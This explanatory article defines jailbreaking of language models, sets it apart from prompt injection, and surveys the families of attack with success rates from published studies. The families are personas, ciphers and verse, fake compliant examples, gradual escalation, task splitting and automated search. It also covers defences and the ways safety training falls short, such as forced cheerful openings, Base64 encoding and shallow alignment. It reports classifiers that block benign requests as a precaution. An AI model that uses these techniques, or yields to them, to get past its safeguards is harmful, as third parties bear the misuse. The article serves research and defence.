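# Jailbreaking of language models, and why the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework treat it as a risk to be controlled

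## What a jailbreak is and what it is not

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. For example, developers train chat assistants to refuse requests to write malware or explain how to make a weapon. A person who rewords such a request until the assistant complies has jailbroken it. The word comes from smartphones, where it meant bypassing the restrictions on Apple's devices so that owners could install software of their choice (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, 2026). Unlike a jailbroken phone, a jailbroken language model is not altered, so the next user meets the same refusals.

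Governments have begun to treat jailbreaks as a risk that developers should control. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law that applies directly in every member state and is backed by fines. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that organisations can adapt, and it carries no penalties of its own. Under either one, a company that wants to show how it handles jailbreaks first has to know what counts as a jailbreak, and specialists do not fully agree on that.

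### How a model answers and how it refuses

A language model continues text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

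P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The software usually draws each token at random from these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. Kumari's news article on jailbreaks, *Explained*, reports Microsoft's warning that a prompt which fails against a safeguard once may get a different result when someone repeats or modifies it.

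Training sets the probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, but after this stage it does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. They give it examples of good answers, and they have people, or other models standing in for people, compare pairs of answers. They then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning in which the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

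So a refusal is a continuation of the text that training has made likely after certain kinds of prompts. The model contains no list of banned topics to check before answering. Developers can add such checks outside the model, such as a classifier, which is a separate model that inspects prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. "Safeguard" covers all such measures against misuse, whether inside the model or around it.

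The user's message is rarely the only text in the prompt. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as a description of the assistant's job and its limits. The product may also fetch documents or web pages and add their contents to the prompt. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report on attacks against AI systems, traces many security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command.

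The markers offer only limited help. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data, and the model resolves conflicts between them by learned rules of thumb. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports an attempt to measure the markers' effect inside the model. The researchers placed the same ordinary web text inside different role markers, so that probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity) could pick up only the effect of the markers. When the researchers then tested text whose style and marker indicated different roles, the probe readings followed the style. Text that imitates the style of another role therefore registers inside the model as coming from that role, and gains its authority.

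A language model tends to refuse certain requests and to follow its system prompt, but whether it does so can depend on how the input is worded. It has no internal check as firm as an operating system's, which looks up a user's permissions and either opens a file or does not.

### Three conditions

A jailbreak requires a safeguard, someone who intends to defeat it, and an attack made only through the model's input. The NIST definition includes all three. Vassilev and colleagues call a jailbreak a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and they define a direct prompting attack as one that the system's primary user carries out by sending it queries.

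The condition about input narrows the concept the most. Microsoft's definition, as Kumari reports it, covers any technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Taken literally, that would include stealing an administrator's password and switching off the filter, which is a conventional security breach and calls for the usual remedies. A jailbreak is different because the attacker needs no more access than every customer has.

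Including intent in the definition keeps accidental lapses from counting as jailbreaks. A novelist who asks for a plausible scene and receives more chemical detail than the developer wanted to allow has found a fault in the safeguards without attacking them. But intent is harder to defend as a criterion, because nobody can read it off a prompt. Under the NIST wording, a failed jailbreak is still a jailbreak because the definition depends on what the attacker intends, while in ordinary speech people tend to reserve the word for prompts that work. A success rate uses both senses, dividing the number of prompts that work by the number of attempts.

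Security engineers would express much of this as a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can access. Vassilev and colleagues list four relevant capabilities for attacks on generative models. An attacker may be able to control some of the training data, send queries, alter outside resources that the model will read, such as web pages, or change the model's parameters. The attacker's knowledge varies independently of these capabilities, from full knowledge of the parameters to none. In the threat model for a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who can send queries and wants to enable misuse. Because this assumes very little about the attacker, it applies to almost every model that the public can use.

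The same engineers distinguish a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, from an exploit, which is a particular way to take advantage of it. With jailbreaks, the vulnerability is the gap in the safeguards and the exploit is the prompt. People who speak of "fixing a jailbreak" often confuse the two, since a developer can quickly block a known prompt without removing the vulnerability. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) observes that any given jailbreak becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters, but sufficiently adversarial input can still get past safety training.

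### What lies next to it

Jailbreaking is most often confused with prompt injection, in which instructions placed in a model's input override what the developer or the user asked for. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how the attack works. If a customer persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, that is only an injection, because the customer has broken the shop's rules without bypassing the model's safety training. A role-play that gets forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because an injection requires an instruction to override.

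Jailbreaks and prompt injection also differ in who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victim is typically someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of the computer that the malware will infect. When a user injects instructions directly, the victim is the company that runs the application. When the instructions are hidden in a document, which is called indirect prompt injection, the victim is often the user. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes them by authority: a jailbreaker is a legitimate user giving an illegitimate command, whereas someone who hides instructions in a document has no authority to give commands at all.

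*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a stricter test. It reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to get the model to do things that no setting would permit, such as weaponising anthrax. Getting it to do something that would be acceptable in another setting, such as revealing a pricing algorithm that an internal auditor might properly see, is direct injection. This test works for anthrax but badly for computer security, where much of what developers block is somebody's ordinary job. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists exploit development and penetration testing among the activities that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block, and concedes that security professionals do both every day. It distinguishes proper from harmful cases by who does the work and under what authorisation. Someone who tricks the model into writing an exploit has surely jailbroken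 it, even though a licensed tester might have been entitled to the same output. The better test is whether the person had to get around a safeguard against misuse.

Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in OWASP's list of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) had already complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats the two as successive steps of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input and a jailbreak then frees the model from its constraints. NIST groups jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks. None of these classifications is factually wrong, but the choice between them has practical effects. Under OWASP's usage, a buyer who reads that a product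 "resists prompt injection" cannot know whether it was tested against malicious documents or malicious customers, and defences against one may do little against the other.

Extracting a system prompt is another separate problem, in which the attacker wants to read the hidden instructions and the harm is a loss of confidentiality. *SoK* classifies it as injection. Anthropic excludes it from the scope of its cyber safeguards and publishes its own system prompts, but a company whose prompt contains trade secrets would consider extraction harmful.

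Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety behaviour, including its refusals, if the developer has released the parameters or offers fine-tuning as a service. Chen and colleagues include such attacks in their survey of jailbreaks, and the outcome may look the same from outside, but the condition about input excludes them. This exclusion is justified because a filter on prompts cannot stop an attacker who runs an altered copy on private hardware. Against such an attacker, the developer's only remaining decision is whether to release the parameters at all.

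An altered image is a jailbreak only if it defeats a safeguard. An adversarial example, in the older sense, is an input that someone has modified so that a model misreads it. For example, a few changes to the surface of a stop sign can make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. This is not a jailbreak, because the sign recogniser had no rule against answering. Many current chat models accept pictures, however, and an attacker can use a doctored picture to get a forbidden request past their refusals. Chen and colleagues call that a jailbreak too, and it meets the three conditions, since the picture is part of the input. It differs from a prompt-based jailbreak only in using an image instead of text.

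Finally, a model may help with something harmful because no rule forbids it. Anthropic lists captcha solving, cheating in games, and scams that involve no malware among the topics outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers. It says that separate classifiers block some of these and that it does not consider others harmful. If a user openly asks for help with one of the unblocked activities and gets it, the user has not bypassed any safeguard. A critic may think the policy is too lax, but fixing that would require a new rule, because making the existing rules harder to evade would not block the request.

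### Four cases

If a model refuses a harmful request in prose and the writer rephrases it as verse to get an answer, using only text, that is a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a test for this in which testers send the model a seed prompt, which is the harmful request in its unmodified form, then send an adversarially transformed version and check whether the model's safety behaviour gets worse. If the model also answers the prose version, the verse did not cause the failure, which belongs to ordinary safety testing.

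Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. This is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because assistants properly forward email when their users ask, and the hidden text overrides the user's instruction without bypassing a refusal. If the hidden text instead gets the assistant to write malware that it was trained to refuse to write, the attack is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. The strict NIST wording would not count even this as a jailbreak, because the author of the page is not the primary user. That seems a quirk of drafting more than a reason to deny that someone has defeated the safeguard.

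A harmful task split into innocent questions is harder to classify. If the questions build on each other within a conversation until the model writes something it would have refused at the outset, that is a jailbreak by a series of prompts, and the harmless early steps are part of the method. If the user instead collects a dozen harmless answers and combines them without the model's help, the model has produced nothing that its developer wished to withhold, and a student might have asked the same questions for an exam. The user has got past a safeguard only if one existed at the level of the whole task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions defences that analyse patterns of misuse after the fact, and a user who spreads questions over several accounts to escape such analysis meets all three conditions. Without such a safeguard, the case is closer to misuse of a library.

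The last case is real, and Kahn (2026) reported it in June 2026 in *‘Fix this code’*. Researchers at Amazon had given Fable 5 some code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but when asked to fix it, it produced patches, which show a reader where the flaws were. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had invited to examine the findings, denied that this was a bypass, because defenders need to be able to make exactly this request. Anthropic called it a bypass but placed it in the mildest class of jailbreak. The request fell within what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

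The researchers used input alone, and they were deliberately probing the safeguards. A programmer who types the same words to get a program working is not jailbreaking. The remaining dispute is about the safeguard. It covered the request to review the code, and the researchers got around it, but it may never have been meant to prevent this. Anthropic's list classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk. The list should be read with some caution, because Anthropic published it after the quarrel and had an interest in the answer. But the same ambiguity arises for any developer who blocks more than it fears in order to be sure of blocking what it does fear. Some users will get around the safeguards to obtain things the developer did not fear, and this will be called a "jailbreak" just as obtaining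 something dangerous would be.

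## The main families of prompt-based jailbreaks

Researchers have published dozens of jailbreak techniques, but most of them exploit one of a few weaknesses. An attacker can wrap the request in a story, change its form so that it no longer looks harmful, fill the prompt with false examples of a compliant assistant, lead up to the goal over several turns, split the task into parts that look innocent, or run a program that searches for an input that works. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, list 34 published attacks, of which only six require the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. ("SoK" is a label for surveys in computer security, and this is a different paper from the catalogue of injection techniques with the same short title.)

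### Thirteen attacks compared

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the requests, the models and the rules for what counts as a success differ. The rule alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which tested seven models, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B was 40.8% with a judge that applied fixed rules and 18.4% with one that assessed the content of the answers.

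Xu and colleagues held these conditions constant. They ran 13 attacks against ten models, using 200 harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench and allowing conversational attacks up to 20 turns. GPT-4o scored the answers, a second model checked the scores, and people settled the disagreements. The table below covers nine of these attacks and four of the models, and shows the percentage of requests for which each attack got a harmful answer. The last column gives the average number of tokens each attack used against a small Llama model, a rough measure of the computing resources it needs.

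| Attack and year | What it relies on | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3-235B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, 2024 | Persuasion | 62.5 | 66.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 13,790 |
| CipherChat, 2023 | Encoding | 9.5 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 0.5 | 3,890 |
| Multijail, 2023 | Translation | 68.5 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 1,827 |
| CodeAttacker, 2024 | Disguise as computer code | 49.5 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 33.0 | 889 |
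| ActorBreaker, 2024 | Escalation over several turns | 70.0 | 64.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 81,789 |
| DrAttack, 2024 | Splitting | 26.5 | 46.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13,734 |
| PAIR, 2023 | Search by a second model | 67.5 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 16.5 | 74,162 |
| LLM-Adaptive, 2024 | Search guided by token probabilities | 95.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 444,005 |
| ReNeLLM, 2023 | Rewording plus a disguised task | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 68.5 | 5,682 |

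The models date from 2023 to 2025, so none of these figures is for a current product. Newer models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. The average success rate across all 13 attacks was 59.2% on GPT-3.5 and 16.8% on o1-mini, but 61.8% on Qwen3, one of the newest models in the comparison.

A model might also do well on a public test set because its training included similar material. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with new requests that had little overlap with HarmBench. LLM-Adaptive still failed every time against o1-mini and succeeded on only 8% of the requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But its success rate against Qwen2.5-Max rose from zero on HarmBench to 74% on the new requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that the newer models' gains mostly carry over to unfamiliar requests. This is true of the averages, but not of Qwen2.5-Max's resistance to LLM-Adaptive.

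### Personas and fiction

A persona attack leaves the request largely intact but changes the situation in which the model is supposed to answer it. The early "Do Anything Now" prompts told the model to play an assistant without restrictions. DeepInception, a 2023 attack, nested fictional scenes inside one another. Anyone can try this by writing a few paragraphs or copying a prompt that someone else has posted.

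Fiction can work as a jailbreak because developers want models to write it. A model that never voices a criminal is of little use to a crime writer, so safety training cannot simply teach it to refuse whenever a criminal speaks. Persuasion relies on a similar ambiguity, because an honest user might offer the same reasons, statistics or appeals to sympathy as an attacker.

Defenders can easily recognise a copied persona prompt because its wording recurs, but a freshly written scene is much harder to detect because it resembles what novelists and game designers send every day. A filter strict enough to stop such scenes would also block many harmless requests. Fiction also makes tests harder to score. Xu and colleagues found that automated judges sometimes misclassify harmful content when it appears in a fictional setting such as a film.

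More recent models resist single persuasive messages fairly well, though not uniformly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. By that standard, such messages worked in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8, and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, the later version of Fable 5.

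### Changes of form

Some jailbreaks change the form of a request but keep its meaning. The attacker may translate the request into a language that is rare in training data, write it in a cipher, spell a sensitive word in ASCII art, or turn the request into a poem. Translation and encoding take almost no skill because free tools can do them, while writing a poem takes some talent or a second model.

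These changes can work when a model understands the altered text well enough to answer it but its refusal training does not carry over to that text. A weak model might therefore resist a cipher only because it cannot decode it, which would fit CipherChat's low success rate on GPT-3.5. But decoding ability cannot be the whole explanation, because the same attack succeeded on 68% of requests with Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models in the comparison.

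In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian and tested them on 25 models from nine providers. Each poem described a scene in metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. Eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, six concerned cyber attacks, and the rest concerned manipulation or loss of control over an AI system. The researchers sent each poem as a single message under the provider's default settings. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems, ranging from none for GPT-5 nano to all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

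Twenty hand-picked poems cannot show how much the verse itself contributes. The group therefore took 1,200 harmful requests from a test set by the industry consortium MLCommons and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them as verse using one fixed instruction. The share of requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. For DeepSeek's models it rose from 9.90% to 72.04%, and for Anthropic's only from 2.11% to 5.24%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave unsafe answers less often to verse (0.60%) than to prose (2.27%), which is hard to reconcile with the word "universal" in the paper's title.

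The absolute figures deserve some caution. Three of the tested models also served as judges, voting on whether each answer was unsafe. Their instructions counted compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so an agreeable but useless answer could count as a successful attack. Bisconti and colleagues believe their figures are probably a lower bound, but they also cite evidence that such judges tend to exaggerate harm, which would make the figures too high. Human raters labelled 600 of the outputs and mostly agreed with the judges. Because the same judges scored prose and verse, the difference between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone.

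Part of the same group later looked for the cause in a single model, Qwen3-14B. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) removed poetic devices from poems that had worked and added them to prose that the model had refused. No single device was decisive. When they removed the rhymes, the model refused 5 of 30 previously successful poems. When they added rhymes, 7 of 30 refused prose requests got through, but in all seven an alarming word had been replaced with a milder one to make the rhyme. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from verse replacing alarming words, together with an accumulation of other oddities.

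Recognising the form of a prompt helps defenders more against some attacks in this family than others. Few ordinary users write in ciphers, so encoded text stands out, and a defender can flag or decode it. Poems are also easy to recognise, but this helps defenders little. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained simple detectors on the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt. The detectors distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly but were much worse at predicting which poems would get an unsafe answer.

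Fixed disguises now rarely work on the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* describes roughly 50,000 attempts on each of its two main targets with h4rm3l, a tool that combines such disguises. The attempts produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%). Other models do worse. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, obfuscation got harmful answers from all seven models, including one that had resisted most other attacks. Good results against ciphers also do not establish that a model can handle unusual style. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) points out that the leading test sets contain mostly very explicit requests, with little linguistic disguise.

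### False examples in the context

A language model is more likely to continue a pattern that appears in its prompt. An attacker can exploit this by including invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to comply with the attacker's own request. Chen and colleagues class this as manipulation of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without a change to its weights.

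The attacker needs a prompt long enough to hold the examples, a person or a less restricted model to write them, and little other skill. The examples make the attack easier to detect, because ordinary messages seldom contain a long imitation of a conversation and a filter can look for one. However, customers sometimes paste in old chat logs for a summary, so the format alone does not prove that a message is an attack.

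It is harder to tell how well current models resist this family than the others. The taxonomy by Xu and colleagues has no category for it. They also excluded a closely related attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, because they wanted to test failures caused by the model's behaviour rather than by outside manipulation of its output.

### Gradual escalation

In a gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden one, building on each answer. Crescendo and ActorBreaker, both from 2024, are the standard examples. A person doing this needs patience and a sense of how far to go at each step, but software can now conduct the whole conversation. Xu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to safety training that mostly uses short exchanges, which makes a long conversation unlike the situations in which the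 model learned to refuse. No single message has to look harmful, so a defender who examines only the latest one may find nothing to block.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network and security company Cisco, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn part comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The rates below are shares of single prompts and of multi-turn attacks.

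| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

A low single-turn rate did not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. The two Grok rows cover the same model under two settings, and its multi-turn rate was about half as high with reasoning on. A customer who knew only the model's name could not tell which rate applied.

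All three of Amazon's Nova models were far easier to jailbreak with a single prompt than in a conversation, which is unexpected if extra turns can only help the attacker. Some of each model's gap may reflect the choice of requests, since the test used 2,006 single prompts but fewer than 100 conversations per model, and the two sets cannot have matched one for one. Conversations also contained almost five attacks on average, so counting the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded could give higher rates than those in the table.

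Conley and Chang selected many of the prompts for their difficulty and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. Their employer, Cisco, also has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and names the Cisco product that provides it. It also cites its earlier study of eight models with freely available weights, where multi-turn rates were two to ten times higher than single-turn ones.

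Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five conversational strategies, at 20.04% across all models. Role-play was the most successful, at 29.89%. Conversation may help attackers mainly by letting them try something else after a refusal, and less by letting them escalate slowly.

Some newer models appear more resistant. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B robustly resisted every multi-turn attack that did not involve training an attacking model. They also resisted trained attackers, except those that had gone through what the paper calls counter-training. GPT-5.4's results were quite different in Cisco's study, so its apparent resistance depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose.

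### Splitting a task

An attacker can split a harmful request into fragments within one prompt and have the model reassemble them. Chen and colleagues describe this as borrowed from conventional computer attacks, where it is called payload splitting. Each fragment passes the filter because it means little by itself, but the model reads them together. DrAttack automated this in 2024. As the first table shows, it still worked on almost half the requests with Qwen3 but on almost none with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini.

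The attacker can also put the parts into separate conversations and assemble the results. This takes no special access, but it requires more knowledge than any other family, because the attacker has to know which parts a task has and how they fit together, and so must already understand much of the subject.

A prompt that contains all the fragments must also indicate how to join them, which gives a defender something to detect. If the fragments are spread over separate conversations, only analyzing usage over time can reveal the attack. Ordinary success rates do not capture it because they score each answer on its own.

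### Automated search

A program can generate candidate prompts, test them and keep the ones that come closest to success. If it has access to the model's weights, it can calculate how changing individual tokens would affect the probability that the model complies. GCG, published in 2023, used this to refine a string of tokens attached to the request, and the result often reads as gibberish. The attacker needs a copy of the weights, suitable hardware and some programming ability, although the published code reduces the amount of programming required.

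An attacker without access to the target's weights can use a second language model to search for a jailbreak. In PAIR, also from 2023, this second model writes a prompt in ordinary prose, receives the target's refusal and tries again. Best-of-N, from 2024, is a simpler method that makes small random changes to the same request and resubmits it until one version gets through. That worked on 42.5% of requests with GPT-3.5 but on less than 5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1-mini. All these methods have the same advantage over the safeguards, which have to hold for every wording to stop the attacker.

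Prompt-based jailbreaks vary widely in the effort they take. LLM-Adaptive used about 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker, which presents the request as a programming task. (Xu and colleagues list LLM-Adaptive in their table among attacks that work through queries, but describe it in their text as one that uses the weights.) More effort does not always produce better results. On Fable 5.1, a full tree search, in which the attacking model explores many branching variations of a prompt, came within a percentage point of the 7.63% that a single persuasive message achieved.

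Searching for a jailbreak on a live service involves sending many similar prompts, most of which fail, and a provider can notice this pattern without understanding any of the prompts. Searching on a private copy of another model avoids this, because the target receives only the finished prompt. Prompts developed on one model often work on others. In tests on three smaller open models, prompts that LLM-Adaptive had developed on other models succeeded 43% of the time. PAIR's prompts succeeded 1.34 times as often on these models as on the ones they were written for. Xu and colleagues suspect that a prompt refined against a well-defended model works more easily on a weaker one.

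### Five defences against the thirteen attacks

Xu and colleagues also tested how well existing defences stop these attacks. They applied five defences, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored each defence as (α − α_d) / α, where α is an attack's success rate without the defence and α_d is its success rate with it. A score of 1 means the defence stopped the attack completely, and 0 means it made no difference.

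Hidden State Guard, which inspects the model's internal activity before it answers, performed best. Successful prompts from different attacks formed separate clusters inside the model, so a prompt that looks innocent as text may still be recognisable from that activity. The defence scored between 96% and 100% against 11 of the 13 attacks on both models, with translation and escalation the exceptions. Against ActorBreaker, it scored only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama, and no other defence stopped even two-thirds of that attack's successes on either model.

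Defences also worked better on some models than on others. A safety reminder in the system prompt stopped DrAttack completely on Llama but had no effect on Mistral. LlamaGuard, a classifier, stopped 90% of otherwise successful CipherChat attacks on Mistral and 22% on Llama. The tests used small models and attacks that were not designed to evade the specific defence. The paper recommends testing internal monitoring against attacks designed to get past it.

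### Where the families run together

ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks, at 66.6%. It uses a language model to reword the request, sometimes with deliberate misspellings, and then embed it in a task such as completing code or filling in a form. It is also the hardest attack to classify, because it combines a change of form, a misleading frame and automated search. Xu and colleagues class it as an attack based on human strategy, and Chen and colleagues as a template. The two papers also classify DeepInception's nested stories differently, one as a multi-turn attack and the other as a template.

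Such disagreements are unavoidable because the categories describe different things. "Persona" describes a prompt's content, "escalation" its arrangement over time, and "automated search" how someone found it. A search program may well arrive at a persona, for example. Xu and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, a sensible convention that hides the other mechanisms.

Verse and fiction overlap as well. The Italian poems tell small stories, and the follow-up study *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) replaced the poems with tales, which succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 10% of the hand-written poems unsafely, but 33% of the tales. Tales could reasonably be classed as either a new form or a fictional frame, but a developer who had tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on only poems or only tales would have misjudged the model.

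Knowing an attack's family also helps much less in predicting its success than knowing which model it targets. In Cisco's data, the average success rates of the five conversational strategies differ by at most ten percentage points, but within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differ by about 80 to 89 points. Attacks can also combine techniques, and a model that withstands a persona, a cipher and a long conversation in separate tests has not been tested against all three together.

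## Why safety training does not close them

Developers have trained models to resist jailbreaks since at least 2023, and the models still differ enormously in how well they do it. The usual argument that training alone cannot finish the job runs as follows:

1. Safety training covers a finite sample of harmful requests.
2. A model's abilities extend to forms of input that its refusals do not reach.
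3. The attacker chooses the input.
4. Therefore, some harmful requests will get an answer.

The first premise is true of any training set, but it proves little by itself. Models also learn grammar from a finite sample, yet they handle new sentences well. If refusals generalised as reliably as grammar, an attacker would fail whatever wording they chose. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, an empirical claim that needs evidence. The conclusion is also fairly weak, since "some" could mean one request in two or one in a million.

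### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why safety training fails. It illustrates both with a mild request for a list of tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused the request when it was made in plain words.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model for several purposes. Pre-training rewards likely continuations of text, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards refusing harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In the stop-sign example, the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless, so the model follows it. People seldom refuse right after agreeing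 enthusiastically, so a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation, and the model lists the tools.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the wording of the phrase mattered. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests with the cheerful opening, but only 6% when a plain greeting replaced it. A related attack gave the model rules that forbade the usual phrases of refusal. It worked on 25% of the requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

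Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more material than safety training. A model can learn to read a format during pre-training without seeing an example of a refusal in it. Wei and colleagues exploited this with Base64, a standard way to write computer data as ordinary letters and digits. A user encodes the stop-sign question, and the model decodes it and answers. Greater capability made GPT-4 easier to jailbreak this way. It answered 34% of the harmful requests in an attack of this kind, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text.

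Combining the two weaknesses worked better than exploiting either alone. On Claude v1.3, the cheerful opening never succeeded, the ban on refusal phrases succeeded on 16% of the requests, and Base64 succeeded on 38%. The three combined succeeded on 66%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method tested got an answer from each model. These figures count any on-topic answer as a success, even an inaccurate one.

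The evidence for both explanations is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls these explanations a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalisation to combined attacks. It hypothesises that techniques a model blocks one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training, and it reports that its experiments support this.

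If the explanations are right, the two problems need different remedies. A developer can reduce mismatched generalisation by adding more formats and languages to the safety training, though the list may never be complete. More examples will not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose fine-tuning penalised it for moving too far from the pre-trained model. The penalty helps preserve the model's abilities, but it also means that training always gives up some safety to keep the model close to one that did not refuse.

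### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

The cheerful opening works because a few words at the start largely determine what follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this is a general weakness, which they call shallow safety alignment. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the same models before that training. At each position k in the harmful answer, they computed

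D(k) = KL( P_trained(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the instruction, y₁ to yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the harmful answer so far, and the two P's are the probabilities each version of the model gives to the next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. D(k) was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how the models began an answer and done little to how they would continue a harmful one.

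A model like this can still pass an ordinary safety test. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if training makes the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if training changes no other token's probability. The test then finds almost no harmful answers. But if an attacker gets the model to begin a harmful answer with its first few tokens in place, the remaining tokens are as likely as they were before safety training.

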